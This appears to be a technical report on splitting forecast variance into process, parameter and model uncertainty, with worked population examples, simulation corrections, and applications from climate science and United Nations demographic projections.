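The law of total variance divides a variance into two parts. Applying it again to one of those parts gives three. With Y for the outcome, M for the model and θ for the model's parameters, the total variance of Y is the sum of

Process = E_M[ E_θ( Var(Y | θ, M) ) ]

Parameter = E_M[ Var_θ( E(Y | θ, M) ) ]

Model = Var_M( E(Y | M) )

The process contribution is the variance among trajectories that share a model and its parameter values, averaged over all models and values. For the parameter contribution, the analyst finds the mean outcome for each set of parameter values, takes the variance of these means within each model, and averages those variances over the models. The model contribution is the variance of the models' mean outcomes. Each average over models uses the models' weights.

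Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, write the formula this way for Bayesian model averaging. They also show that the law can be applied to two unknowns in either order. The order doesn't affect the process term or the total, but it generally changes the amount assigned to each unknown. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) identifies five ways of splitting the variance of a single hierarchical model, all with the same total.

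It makes more sense to put the model before the parameters, because a parameter has meaning only within a model. A drift, for example, exists only in the random walk, and a long-run level only in a mean-reverting model. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider the reverse order mathematically possible but statistically inappropriate for model averaging.

The parameter term measures only shifts in the mean, so some parameters never appear in it. The yearly standard deviation of the example stock, for instance, affects the spread of the log stock but not its mean. With an estimate from 20 growth rates, uncertainty about this standard deviation raises both the process variance and the parameter variance of the random walk by about 12%, so their shares stay the same. Yet the same uncertainty nearly doubles the chance of fewer than 100 animals in year 50. Uncertainty about a parameter can therefore strongly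 affect the chance of rare outcomes without changing the shares of variance.

### A worked example with two models

Model A is the random walk with drift. Model B assumes that the herd is approaching a limit. Each year the log stock closes 20% of its gap to a level 0.2 above today's, or about 1,220 animals. Both models have yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each has a weight of one half. For brevity, the example treats the shock size and model B's return rate as known, so the only uncertain parameters are A's drift and B's level. The estimate of B's level has a variance of 0.0125, based on 20 years of data for a stock that returns this slowly.

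For model A after h years:

- Mean change in the log stock = 0.02h
- Process variance = 0.01h
- Parameter variance = 0.0005h²

For model B, a fraction 0.8^h of the initial gap remains after h years. A shock fades at the same rate, so its variance shrinks by a factor of 0.64 each year:

- Mean change in the log stock = 0.2(1 − 0.8^h)
- Process variance = 0.01(1 − 0.64^h)/0.36
- Parameter variance = 0.0125(1 − 0.8^h)²

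At 10 years, the process variance is 0.100 for model A and 0.0275 for model B, with an average of 0.0637. The parameter variances are 0.050 and 0.0100, with an average of 0.0300. The mean changes are 0.200 and 0.179, which differ by only 0.0215. With equal weights, the model variance is a quarter of the square of that difference, or about 0.0001. The table shows the same calculations for longer horizons.

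| | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: mean change | 0.200 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| Model A: process variance | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Model A: parameter variance | 0.050 | 0.200 | 1.250 |
| Model B: mean change | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| Model B: process variance | 0.0275 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| Model B: parameter variance | 0.0100 | 0.0122 | 0.0125 |
| Process contribution | 0.0637 (68%) | 0.1139 (49%) | 0.2639 (25%) |
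| Parameter contribution | 0.0300 (32%) | 0.1061 (46%) | 0.6313 (60%) |
| Model contribution | 0.0001 (0.1%) | 0.0102 (4%) | 0.1600 (15%) |
| Total variance | 0.0938 | 0.2302 | 1.0551 |

The process share falls from 68% to 25% even though the process contribution quadruples, because the parameter and model contributions grow faster. Anyone who reports shares should therefore also give the total variance, or a reader may conclude that chance contributes less in absolute terms at long horizons.

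Nearly all the parameter contribution at 50 years (0.625 of 0.631) comes from model A. Model A's share is even larger when variance is calculated in numbers of animals, because its mean is about 6,500 animals, compared with 1,250 for model B. On that scale, the total variance is 45% process, 49% parameter and 6% model.

### What the model share leaves out

The choice between A and B strongly affects the projection at 50 years, even though the model share of the variance is only 15%. The total variance is 1.75 under A and 0.04 under B. The 80% range is 500 to 14,800 animals under A and 940 to 1,580 under B. The chance of fewer than 500 animals in that year is 10% under A and about 4 in a million under B.

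The model term compares only the models' means. If B's level were 1.0 above today's log stock instead of 0.2, the term would be zero, even though A's variance would still be more than 40 times B's. Chaudhuri and colleagues take a small model term to mean that the choice of model matters little for prediction. This is true of the central forecast but can be badly wrong for the interval.

The 15% can be read as the average reduction in variance from learning which model is true. The variance would fall from 1.06 by 96% if B were true and rise by 66% if A were true. The average of the two outcomes is 0.90, which is 15% below 1.06. A biologist who spent ten years establishing whether crowding limits the herd would almost certainly think she had learned more than a 15% reduction suggests.

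A normal approximation also gives the wrong combined range, because a mixture of a wide and a narrow distribution is far from normal. Simulating the mixture gives an 80% range of about 810 to 8,280 animals at 50 years. A normal distribution on the log scale with the same mean and total variance would give 490 to 6,800.

### Nested simulation and the noise that leaks upward

Most projection models are too complicated for formulas like these, and the analyst estimates the three terms by simulation. The two-loop simulation for parameters gains a third loop on the outside, over models:

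1. Take each of the K models in turn.
2. Draw J sets of parameter values from that model's posterior distribution.
3. For every set, run N trajectories with fresh shocks to the chosen horizon.
4. Record the mean and the variance of the N outcomes.

The average of the recorded variances estimates the process contribution. The other two terms need a correction. As in the two-loop simulation, chance variation in the means of the sets inflates the variance among them. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, prove that the excess is exactly the variance remaining within the sets divided by N. So, for equally weighted models,

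Parameter = variance of the set means within a model − (average variance within sets)/N, averaged over models

Model = variance of the model means − (1 − 1/K) × (average variance of the set means)/J

where the variance of the model means has K, not K − 1, as its divisor.

In model A at 10 years, the true parameter variance is 0.05 and the process variance is 0.10. With ten trajectories per parameter set, the uncorrected parameter variance averages 0.06. With two, it averages 0.10, double the true value, because some process uncertainty is mistaken for uncertainty due to lack of data.

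The model term is the most vulnerable to sampling error because it is often the smallest. Suppose the analyst draws 100 parameter sets for each model and runs ten trajectories per set. At 10 years the uncorrected model variance averages 0.00030, but the true value is 0.00012. The correction removes this bias, but the estimated difference between the two model means would still have a random error of about 0.027, which is larger than the true difference of 0.0215. She would need thousands of parameter draws to measure the model term.

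Without the correction, an analyst with a fixed budget has to choose between more parameter draws and more trajectories per draw. Zhang and Chen give a formula for the best balance. For model A at 10 years and a budget of 200,000 trajectories, the formula gives about 2,150 draws with 93 trajectories each, and the estimate of the parameter variance is then typically off by nearly 4%. With the correction, three trajectories per draw are best, and the typical error falls to about 1%. This works only if parameter draws are easy to generate. A demographer whose fitted model comes with 4,000 posterior draws cannot produce the 66,000 that this design needs.

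A shortcut is to run two trajectories with the same parameter values but independent shocks, repeat this for many parameter draws, and calculate the covariance between the paired outcomes. The paired outcomes vary together only because they share parameters, so this covariance equals the variance due to the parameters. The correlation within pairs is therefore the parameter share of the total variance, which in model A is 0.33 at 10 years and 0.71 at 50. *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (2016) derives an exact bias correction for estimators of this type.

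Pairs give poor estimates when a source contributes little, because the covariance is then a small difference between two large numbers. Zhang and Chen recommend a variant by Owen, which uses four sets of inputs, for sources that contribute less than about 10% of the variance. They also warn against combining the corrections with Latin hypercube sampling, a popular scheme that spreads the draws evenly over each input's range. The corrections rely on independent draws, so even spacing can make them unreliable unless each set contains many trajectories.

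### Dietze's linear formula

Ecologists often use a formula that needs no simulation. Dietze writes next period's state as a function f of the current state Y, outside drivers X such as weather, and parameters θ, plus a random error ε. A straight-line approximation to f then gives

Var[Y(t+1)] ≈ (∂f/∂Y)² Var[Y(t)] + (∂f/∂X)² Var[X] + (∂f/∂θ)² (Var[θ] + Var[α]) + Var[ε]

Here α is real variation in the parameters between years or places, as when a hard winter lowers survival. Each source contributes its own variance multiplied by the square of the model's sensitivity to it. A well-known parameter can therefore contribute more variance than a poorly known one if the outcome responds to it much more strongly.

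The sensitivity to the current state, ∂f/∂Y, applies again at every step. If this sensitivity is above 1, an error in the starting stock grows exponentially, which is why weather forecasters invest so heavily in measuring today's atmosphere. If it is below 1, the error fades. Dietze's last two sources, α and ε, are mostly process uncertainty in this report's terms, although he also counts errors in the equations under ε.

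His example is the carbon that an old-growth forest in Michigan exchanges with the air. He fitted a linear model to 16 days of half-hourly measurements. In the model, about 80% of each flux carries over to the next half-hour, and sunlight and temperature also affect the flux. He forecast the following 16 days with 500 simulated runs, using 21 versions of the weather forecast.

| Quantity and method | Starting conditions | Parameters | Weather | Process error |
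|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hourly flux, linear formula | 2.9% | 4.2% | 11.5% | 81.4% |
| Half-hourly flux, simulation | 0.3% | 6.1% | 21.1% | 72.6% |
| Cumulative flux, simulation | 0.03% | 56.6% | 39.4% | 4.0% |

The forest shows the same contrast between short and long periods as the example stock's growth over one year and over fifty. Process errors average out over 768 half-hours, but a parameter error stays the same throughout a run and, in Dietze's words, "behaves like a bias". A carbon accountant who wants the total for the period should therefore collect more data to estimate the parameters more precisely, even though parameter error hardly affects any single half-hour.

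Dietze derived the formula by assuming that the covariances between sources are negligible. This assumption can fail badly for a projection over many years. In model A the sensitivities to the current log stock and to the drift are both 1, so each year the formula adds the drift's variance of 0.0005. After 50 years it gives a parameter variance of 50 × 0.0005 = 0.025, whereas the true value is 1.25.

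The missing part is the covariance between the stock and the drift. If the true drift is higher than the estimate, the stock is also higher than projected after one year, and the same drift then pushes it further up. After t years the covariance between the log stock and the drift is 0.0005t. The full formula for the next year's variance includes twice this covariance:

Var[x(t+1)] = Var[x(t)] + Var[μ] + 2 Cov[x(t), μ] + s²

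Over 50 years, the covariance terms contribute 0.0005 × 50 × 49 = 1.225 to the parameter variance, and the yearly variances contribute 0.025, for a total of 1.25. Without the covariance terms, the parameter share at 50 years would be 5% instead of 71%. Leaving them out is mathematically equivalent to redrawing the drift every year in a simulation.

The error is smaller, though still large, for a population that returns to a level. For model B, the formula gives a long-run parameter variance of 0.0014, a ninth of the true 0.0125. In general, when the level is uncertain, the formula's variance is too small by a factor of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), where φ is the yearly carry-over fraction, 0.8 in model B.

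The remedy is to treat each parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, and to update its covariance with the stock at every step. This makes the result exact for linear models. Dietze's simulations avoided the problem because each run kept its own parameter values throughout. The version without covariances works well for a single step if the errors in the starting stock and the parameters are independent.

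### Variance that two sources produce together

Sources often interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose a herd is either resistant or susceptible to a parasite, the biologist doesn't know which, and the winter may be mild or hard. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the herd's size in spring for each.

| | Mild winter | Hard winter | Average |
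|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant herd | 1,100 | 1,060 | 1,080 |
| Susceptible herd | 1,020 | 740 | 880 |
| Average | 1,060 | 900 | 980 |

The total variance is 20,000. Susceptibility contributes parameter uncertainty and the winter contributes process uncertainty, but the worst outcome occurs only when a hard winter coincides with a susceptible herd. A hard winter kills 280 animals in a susceptible herd and 40 in a resistant one.

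Analysts can divide the total variance of 20,000 in several ways. A one-at-a-time analysis varies one source while holding the other fixed. Starting from a resistant herd and a mild winter, it gives very little variance from either source. Starting from a susceptible herd and a hard winter, it gives more than twice the total.

A sequential analysis switches the sources on one after another and credits each with the resulting increase in variance. Dietze did this in his carbon simulations, adding parameters, weather, starting conditions and process error, in that order. The shares always add up to the total, but they depend on the order and on the values at which the analyst holds the sources that are still switched off.

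Averaging over the other source removes this dependence on fixed values. The Sobol' index of a source is the variance of the mean outcome for each value of that source, divided by the total variance. The two kinds of herd have mean outcomes of 1,080 and 880, with a variance of 10,000, so the herd's index is 50%. The two kinds of winter have means of 1,060 and 900, which give an index of 32%. The remaining 18% comes from the interaction between herd and winter.

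The law of total variance includes this interaction in the contribution of whichever source comes last. In the three-level formula, the parameter is on the outside and process is inside, so the interaction counts towards process. A Shapley allocation, based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for sharing the gains of cooperation, averages a source's contribution over all possible orders. With two sources, this splits the interaction equally.

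| Method | Parameter | Process | Unallocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, from resistant and mild | 1,600 (8%) | 400 (2%) | 18,000 (90%) |
| One at a time, from susceptible and hard | 25,600 (128%) | 19,600 (98%) | −25,200 (−126%) |
| Sequential from resistant and mild, parameter first | 1,600 (8%) | 18,400 (92%) | 0 |
| Sequential from resistant and mild, process first | 19,600 (98%) | 400 (2%) | 0 |
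| Law of total variance, parameter outside | 10,000 (50%) | 10,000 (50%) | 0 |
| Law of total variance, process outside | 13,600 (68%) | 6,400 (32%) | 0 |
| Sobol' | 10,000 (50%) | 6,400 (32%) | 3,600 (18%) |
| Shapley | 11,800 (59%) | 8,200 (41%) | 0 |

The parameter share therefore ranges from 8% to 128% for the same herd and outcomes. The one-at-a-time results are the least useful because they only describe variation near a single case. Among the others, the best choice depends on what the analyst could learn. The biologist can test the herd for resistance before the winter, which would lower the variance from 20,000 to 10,000 on average, but she can't know in autumn how hard the winter will be. That is a good reason to condition on the parameter first and count the interaction as part of the process share.

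Shapley shares always add up to 100%, even with many sources and interactions, and they treat all sources alike. However, they don't measure how much a particular experiment would reduce the variance. Testing the herd reduces it by 50%, while the Shapley share of 59% doesn't correspond to any experiment.

The Sobol' decomposition assumes that the inputs vary independently. This assumption fails for parameters estimated from the same data, such as the intercept and slope of a fitted line. An analyst can treat such parameters as one group or use Shapley shares, which add up to the total variance even when the inputs are correlated.

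In the example stock, the interaction depends on the scale. On the log scale, the errors from the drift and the shocks add, so model A has no interaction and every order gives a parameter share of 71% at 50 years. In numbers of animals, the errors multiply, and the drift alone contributes 52% of the variance, the shocks alone 14%, and their interaction 34%. Putting process on the outside would add the whole interaction to the parameter share, raising it to 86%, while the Shapley share, which includes half the interaction, is 69%.

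In Akash B V's cropland model, interactions accounted for about 57% of the variance on average. He ranked individual biological parameters by dividing the parameters' own share of the variance, estimated from Sobol' indices, in proportion to the results of a one-at-a-time analysis. That ranking covers less than half of the variance and could place a parameter that matters mainly in dry years too low. His shares also leave out process error, so they apply only to uncertainty from inputs.

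### What climate scientists learned from the same exercise

Climate scientists have divided projection variance for longer and on a larger scale than most demographers and ecologists. Internal variability in their work is the natural fluctuation of the climate, and it corresponds to process uncertainty. Scenario uncertainty is uncertainty about future emissions, an outside driver. Model uncertainty is the difference between climate models. It includes parameter uncertainty because each modelling centre usually publishes its model with one set of parameter values.

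Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used 15 models and three emissions scenarios, with one run for each combination. They fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial, to each run from 1950 to 2099. They estimated internal variability from the scatter of the runs around their curves and assumed it was constant over time. They estimated model uncertainty from the variance among the models' curves, and scenario uncertainty from the variance among the scenario averages. They then added the three variances, assuming that the sources do not interact.

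For the coming decade, internal variability made up 40–60% of the uncertainty about temperature in most regions. Four decades ahead, model uncertainty dominated almost everywhere and exceeded 70% of the variance at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty dominated over much of the globe. Hawkins and Sutton concluded that better science could reduce much of the uncertainty for the next few decades.

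Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions*, dropped the polynomial and the assumption of no interaction. They applied analysis of variance, which compares group averages, to 42 runs from seven models that had at least two runs for each of the three scenarios. Model and scenario interact because some models respond more strongly than others to the same change in emissions. The interaction's share of the total variance levelled off at about 5% after two decades, and by late in the century it was larger than the share from internal variability.

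With only two runs per combination, some internal variability is counted as interaction, the same kind of error that nested simulation has to correct. Even if models and scenarios did not interact, chance differences between pairs of runs would produce an apparent interaction averaging 57% of the reported internal variability. That reported figure is itself too low because, as Yip and colleagues point out, their formula understates internal variability by half if the two runs are a sample from all possible runs. Noise could therefore explain much of the interaction in the early decades, but only part of it later.

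The choice of runs also affected the result. Some models had more than two runs, and the statistician Paul Northrop repeated the analysis with all 97,200 possible selections of two per combination. In a 2013 *Reply* to his comments, Yip, Ferro and colleagues agreed that the results were sensitive to the selection, although their main conclusions held in the six selections they checked.

The polynomial could be properly tested once modelling centres began to run one model dozens of times from slightly different starting points. Lehner et al. (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, used seven such collections of 16 to 100 runs each. They applied the 2009 method to the runs of a single model, treating each run as if it came from a different model. The model uncertainty should have been zero, since all the runs used the same equations.

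A climate can stay warm or cool for several decades by chance, and a flexible curve fitted to one run treats such a swing as part of the model's response to emissions. For global temperature, the resulting false model uncertainty peaked at about 10% of the total around 2020 and fell below 5% by 2040. It peaked at about 25% for global precipitation, and for temperature over the British Isles it reached between 10% and 50%, depending on the model. For local precipitation in the fourth decade, the older, single-run method put model uncertainty at 59% on average worldwide, compared with 34% from the large ensembles.

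The mistake would be far worse for a population that follows a random walk. Suppose an analyst runs model A once for each of several supposedly different models, all with the same drift, and fits a straight line to each 50-year trajectory. The rises of the fitted lines would have a variance of about 0.60, which is more than the true process variance of 0.50, and all of it would look like disagreement between models. With many trajectories per model, the analyst could average them to estimate each model's expected path without fitting a curve.

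Lehner et al. also found that climate models differ in how much internal variability they simulate, and averaging over the models hides this. At the start of the century, internal variability's share of the uncertainty in global temperature differed by almost 50 percentage points between the most and least variable models. For summer rain in the Sahel, the share ranged from 40% to 80% in the first half of the century. The simplest remedy is to recalculate the shares with each model's own variance and publish the range.

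The shares can also change sharply from one generation of models to the next. Model uncertainty accounted on average for 26% of the variance in local temperature four decades ahead in one generation of climate models and 65% in the next, although the climate itself had not become harder to predict. Some of the newer models simulate much more warming in response to greenhouse gases, and their scenarios start to diverge later, which lowers the scenario share.

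## What separations have found for human populations

Demographers can divide the uncertainty in a national projection by component of change (fertility, mortality, migration and the starting population) or by kind (parameter, model and process). Most demographic work divides it by component, because the cohort-component method handles the components one at a time. Each component's uncertainty can also be divided by kind, since each component has its own parameters, competing equations and chance events.

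| | Parameter | Model | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility | How fast the birth rate is falling | Whether very low fertility recovers | Baby booms and slumps |
| Mortality | The yearly gain in life expectancy | Whether gains slow at high ages | Epidemics, heatwaves |
| Migration | The long-run average rate | Whether past averages say anything about the future | Wars, sudden changes in the law |
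| Starting population | The size of the census undercount | How to correct the census | None, because these people already exist |

The United Nations also publishes a division of projected population growth by cause, which is easy to confuse with a division of the uncertainty. It compares scenarios, such as one with zero migration and one with normal migration, and attributes the difference in population to migration. Most of a country's projected growth may come from its young age structure, which is almost certain, while most of the uncertainty comes from future fertility.

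### Norway to 2050

In *Why population forecasts should be probabilistic*, Keilman, Pham and Hetland (2002) separated the kinds of uncertainty in a projection for a whole country, which few studies have done. They simulated Norway's population 5,000 times from 1996 to 2050, using time-series models for total fertility (the average number of children per woman at current rates), the mean age at childbearing, life expectancy for each sex, and the numbers of immigrants and emigrants. Each simulation used one random draw of the models' coefficients and new random shocks every year. They then repeated the simulations with the coefficients fixed at their best estimates and measured how much the prediction intervals narrowed.

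The last column of the table shows the narrowing as a share of variance. If the width of an interval is proportional to the standard deviation, an interval that narrows by 24% has 0.76², or 58%, of its original variance, so the coefficients accounted for the other 42%.

| Quantity in 2050 | Width of 95% interval | Narrowing with fixed coefficients | Approximate parameter share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
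| Total population | 4.2 million | 4% | 8% |
| People aged 67+ per person aged 20–66 | 0.285 | 10% | 19% |
| Total fertility, without limits | 5.6 children | 8% | 15% |
| Life expectancy, men | 10.9 years | 13% | 24% |
| Life expectancy, women | 12.2 years | 24% | 42% |
| Immigrants a year | 21,900 | 28% | 48% |
| Emigrants a year | 19,100 | 1% | 2% |

Parameter uncertainty therefore matters a great deal for some inputs and little for the total. The contrast between immigrants and emigrants arises partly because the immigration model has three coefficients to estimate, while the emigration model, a random walk with drift, has one. Over 53 years, uncertainty in a drift estimated from 30 yearly changes should account for more than 60% of the variance. But Keilman and colleagues held migration levels constant from 2000 because the intervals had become implausibly wide, so the drift applied for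 only a few years.

A similar decision lowered the parameter share for the total population. Without limits, the 95% interval for fertility in 2050 ran from 0.6 to 6.1 children per woman, so they discarded every path on which fertility left the range from 0.5 to 4.0. Extreme fertility came more often from an extreme coefficient than from extreme shocks, so the rule mostly removed parameter uncertainty. With the limits in place, fixing the coefficients hardly changed the fertility interval. The 8% for the total population therefore reflects both the data and what three demographers considered possible.

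The table also leaves out two sources of uncertainty. Birth rates estimated from a small population contain chance variation, and the smooth curve that describes births by mother's age does not fit perfectly. For fertility, ignoring both narrowed the unrestricted 95% interval by 1.7 children, more than fixing the coefficients did. Keilman and colleagues could not include them for mortality because the estimates became unstable.

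### Which component matters at which age

The Norwegian intervals widen faster than the forecast horizon. The 80% interval for the total population is 1.1 million wide in 2025 (4.3 to 5.4 million) and 2.7 million wide in 2050 (3.7 to 6.4 million). Births explain much of the widening. Most parents of small children in 2030 were born after the projection began, so uncertainty about the number of mothers compounds uncertainty about their fertility.

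The main source of uncertainty depends on age. People whose age exceeds the length of the forecast were already alive when it began, so only deaths and migration can change their number. Keilman and colleagues found the 2030 intervals for people under 20 so wide that they called the forecast for them uninformative. Uncertainty is smallest in middle age and grows again among the old. For women aged 95 and over, the two-thirds interval is 27% of the median in 2010, 61% in 2030 and 97% in 2050. School planners therefore face mainly uncertainty about fertility, and nursing home planners mainly uncertainty about mortality.

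Migration's contribution can be estimated roughly from the published intervals. Those for 2050 imply standard deviations of about 5,600 immigrants and 4,900 emigrants a year, or 7,400 for net migration if the two are independent. If each path keeps its own level for 50 years, the errors add up to a standard deviation of 370,000 people, which accounts for about 12% of the variance of the total population. If the levels vary independently from year to year, the standard deviation is only 52,000 people, or 0.2% of the variance. Neither figure counts the migrants' children. As with the example stock's drift, the contribution depends far more on how long an error lasts than on its size in one year.

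Keilman and colleagues assumed that fertility, mortality and migration vary independently, since they knew of no evidence of correlation between them in countries like Norway. Under this assumption, the component variances nearly add up to the total variance. In poorer countries, one disaster can raise deaths, lower births and drive people abroad, so dividing the variance by component would require an interaction term.

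A comparison of life expectancy forecasts shows that the width of the prediction interval depends substantially on modelling choices. The 95% interval for 2050 was 15.3 years wide for Finnish men, about 12 years for the Dutch and only 3.3 years for Canadians, whose forecast used the Lee-Carter model with broad age groups. These differences partly reflect the countries, but the choice of age groups also matters. For the United States, the Lee-Carter model gave an interval of 5.2 years with five-year age groups and 8.3 years with single ages, a variance two and a half times as large.

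### The fertility curve in the United Nations method

The United Nations has to project more than 200 countries, many with poor data, so it cannot fit a separate time-series model to each. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes the method that the Population Division adapted for its official intervals. The method uses a pattern of fertility decline that most countries have shared. Fertility falls from a high level at a pace that depends on the level already reached, and the decline slows as fertility approaches about two children per woman.

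The expected yearly fall in fertility f is the difference between two S-shaped curves:

pace(f) = d × [L((f − a)/u) − L((f − b)/v)], with L(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−4.4z))

Fertility falls by at most d a year. The decline speeds up around level b and tapers off around level a, and the widths u and v determine how gradual these changes are. Suppose d is 0.12 children a year, a is 2.2, u is 1.6, b is 6 and v is 1.5. Fertility then falls by 0.12 a year at 4 children per woman, by 0.08 at 2.5 and by 0.04 at 2.

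Each year's fertility equals the previous year's, minus this expected fall, plus a random shock. The five constants are the source of parameter uncertainty, and the shocks are the source of process uncertainty. Fertility would drop from 4 to 3.0 in ten years if d were 0.10 instead of 0.12, and to 2.7 if d were 0.14. Shocks with a standard deviation of 0.05 a year would add a spread of roughly 0.15 over those ten years. An error in d repeats every year, like the error in the example stock's drift, whereas the shocks partly cancel out.

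### Pooling the countries

In 2014, most countries had at most twelve five-year observations from which to estimate five constants. Raftery and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical model, which treats each country's constants as draws from a worldwide distribution and estimates that distribution from all countries together. Estimates for a country with a long fertility decline depend mostly on its own record, while estimates for a country whose decline has barely started depend mostly on other countries' records. As with using similar herds to estimate the example stock's growth, the gain in precision is real only if the countries are similar enough to pool.

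The Population Division now uses yearly data. It draws 250,000 curves and uses a sample of them to simulate 2,000 fertility paths per country. The average of these paths is its medium projection.

A second equation takes over once the decline has ended:

f(t+1) = μ + ρ(f(t) − μ) + shock

In the model, fertility returns to a long-run level μ, and a fraction ρ of any deviation carries over from one five-year period to the next. In the first version, μ was 2.1 children for every country, ρ was 0.89 and the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.10. With these values, the standard deviation of process variation around μ settles at about 0.22 children, and half of any deviation disappears in roughly 30 years.

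Stuart Basten, David Coleman and Baochang Gu objected in 2012 that fertility in East Asia might not recover to 2.1. Raftery and colleagues responded by giving each country its own μ and ρ, again drawn from a worldwide distribution. This lowered Singapore's long-run level from 2.1 to 1.5 but hardly changed the level for most other low-fertility countries. Singapore's drop of 0.6 children is nearly three times the standard deviation from the shocks, so the old intervals for Singapore had left out the largest source of uncertainty.

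This turned a disagreement between models into a parameter that could be estimated from data. By the United Nations 2024 revision, 39 countries or areas had completed the fertility decline, up from 21 in 2010, and their fertility in 2100 is projected to average 1.62, with a 95% interval from 1.33 to 1.85. The model still assumes that the worldwide average of μ cannot exceed 2.1, that every country's fertility eventually fluctuates around a stable level, and that the conditions behind past declines persist. Girls' education and access to contraception affect the projection only through their past effects, so a sudden expansion of schooling could push fertility below the projected path.

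### Life expectancy and the conversion to people

The model for life expectancy has the same design. Women's yearly gain is an expected gain plus a random shock. The expected gain depends on the level already reached and on six constants for each country, drawn from a worldwide distribution. The Population Division then simulates the gap between women and men and subtracts it from female life expectancy to get male life expectancy.

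The main judgement is how fast life expectancy can keep rising where it is already high, since the leading countries have no one ahead of them to learn from. Raftery and colleagues allowed a long-run gain of up to 1.15 years per five-year period (0.23 a year), based on 170 years of rising record life expectancy. The United Nations now allows at most 0.133 a year, based on the slower rise in the oldest age at death in countries such as Sweden and Norway. For a country already gaining at the long-run pace, the choice of limit can change projected life expectancy in 2100 by up to 7.5 years. Each version's intervals include uncertainty about the gain below its limit, but not about the limit itself.

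Analysts also narrowed the permitted range of the standard model's constants for 80 countries, because they judged its life expectancy implausibly high for 56 of them and implausibly low for 24. They based the narrower ranges on the experience of leading countries in the same region. The estimate of parameter uncertainty for these 80 countries therefore looks statistical but is partly expert judgement.

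The last steps turn the paths into people:

1. For each of 2,000 trajectories, take one path each for fertility, life expectancy and net migration.
2. Convert total fertility into birth rates by mother's age, and life expectancy into death rates by age and sex, using standard patterns.
3. Run the cohort-component method year by year to 2100.
4. Add up the countries within each trajectory to get regional and world totals, and only then calculate the intervals.

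The order in step 4 matters because adding up the ends of the national intervals does not give the ends of the world interval. Countries are rarely all at the same end at once, just as the three components in a high variant are rarely all high together. The Population Division also adds a correlation between countries' fertility, because neighbouring countries can share a fast or slow decline that the curves do not capture.

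### What the United Nations intervals contain

The intervals combine parameter and process uncertainty for fertility, life expectancy and migration, and the United Nations does not separate the two. An analyst could do so with its open-source software by running several trajectories for each draw of the constants, as in the nested simulation for the example stock. This method cannot recover the model contribution, because every trajectory comes from the same equations.

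The intervals exclude uncertainty about the baseline population and about past mortality and migration rates. They also exclude uncertainty about when a given number of births occur, because the conversion in step 2 uses a fixed procedure. Raftery and colleagues argued in 2014 that such omissions had not noticeably harmed the method's calibration in a test on 1990 to 2010. This is plausible for countries with a recent census.

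The assumption that the current population is known exactly is harder to accept for the 23 countries whose last usable count is from before 2009. Lebanon's is from 1932, Afghanistan's from 1979 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's from 1984. If the estimate of Congolese population growth since 1984 were off by 0.3 percentage points a year, today's figure would be about 13% wrong. That error would carry into every future year, and the published interval for next year's population would be far too narrow.

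### Adding uncertainty about past fertility

About 120 countries lack a long-standing, high-quality register of births, so demographers estimate fertility there from surveys and censuses. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (Liu and Raftery, 2018) extends the United Nations method to include the errors in these sources. It adds a level to the hierarchical model, in which each survey estimate equals the true fertility plus a bias and a random error that depend on the kind of survey and the method of estimation.

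Nigeria has 128 such fertility estimates. The best, direct estimates from the Demographic and Health Surveys, had a typical error of 0.4 children per woman, while some indirect estimates had typical errors above 1.3. The official figure for 2015 was about 5.7 children per woman, so an error of 0.4 makes the yearly number of births about 7% wrong. The error carries into later births because about half of the babies are girls, who may later have children. It also distorts the estimated pace of fertility decline, much as a miscount in the last year of the example stock's record affects both its starting size and its drift.

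To test the extension, Liu and Raftery used data up to 2005 to project fertility in 201 countries for 2005–2010 and 2010–2015.

| | Older method | With uncertain past fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (children per woman) | 0.250 | 0.242 |
| Outcomes inside the 80% interval | 74.0% | 79.6% |
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | 86.7% | 94.5% |

The central projections barely improved, but the intervals became almost perfectly calibrated. The coverage of the older intervals also gives a rough estimate of the variance they missed. If the errors are about normal, an 80% interval that contains 74% of outcomes leaves out 23% of the variance, and a 95% interval that contains 86.7% leaves out 41%. Uncertainty about past fertility appears to contribute between a quarter and two fifths of the variance in fertility five to ten years ahead, averaged over all countries. The contribution is close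 to zero in countries with good registers, so it must be above the average in many others.

The outcomes used in the test, for 2005 to 2015, were official estimates, which Liu and Raftery assumed contain errors but no consistent bias. If the official analysts overestimated African fertility in every period, the method would repeat the mistake and the test would not reveal it. Liu and Raftery also had to leave out China, where families hid births from the authorities under the one-child policy.

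The extension applied to fertility rates but not to population totals. Liu and Raftery expected a large effect on the totals, because the countries whose past fertility is least certain mostly have the highest fertility, and differences in fertility compound over generations. They predicted that the existing 80% interval for sub-Saharan Africa's population in 2100, 3.4 to 4.8 billion, would widen. The Population Division has included uncertainty about past fertility since its 2022 revision.

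### Adding uncertainty about migration

Until 2024 the official intervals did not include uncertainty about future migration. The 2024 revision was the first to project migration probabilistically, using Jonathan Azose and Adrian Raftery's method. In this method, each country's net migration rate (arrivals minus departures per 1,000 people) returns towards a long-run average after every shock. The average, the speed of return and the size of the shocks come from another hierarchical model, fitted to data from 1950 to 2023.

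The Population Division changed the results for many countries. It chose a different reference period for 42, set a date for migration to return to normal for 28, mostly after recent refugee movements, and imposed its own long-run rate for 32. It also capped migration to six Gulf states, following 2016 work by Azose and colleagues on preventing migration from growing without limit.

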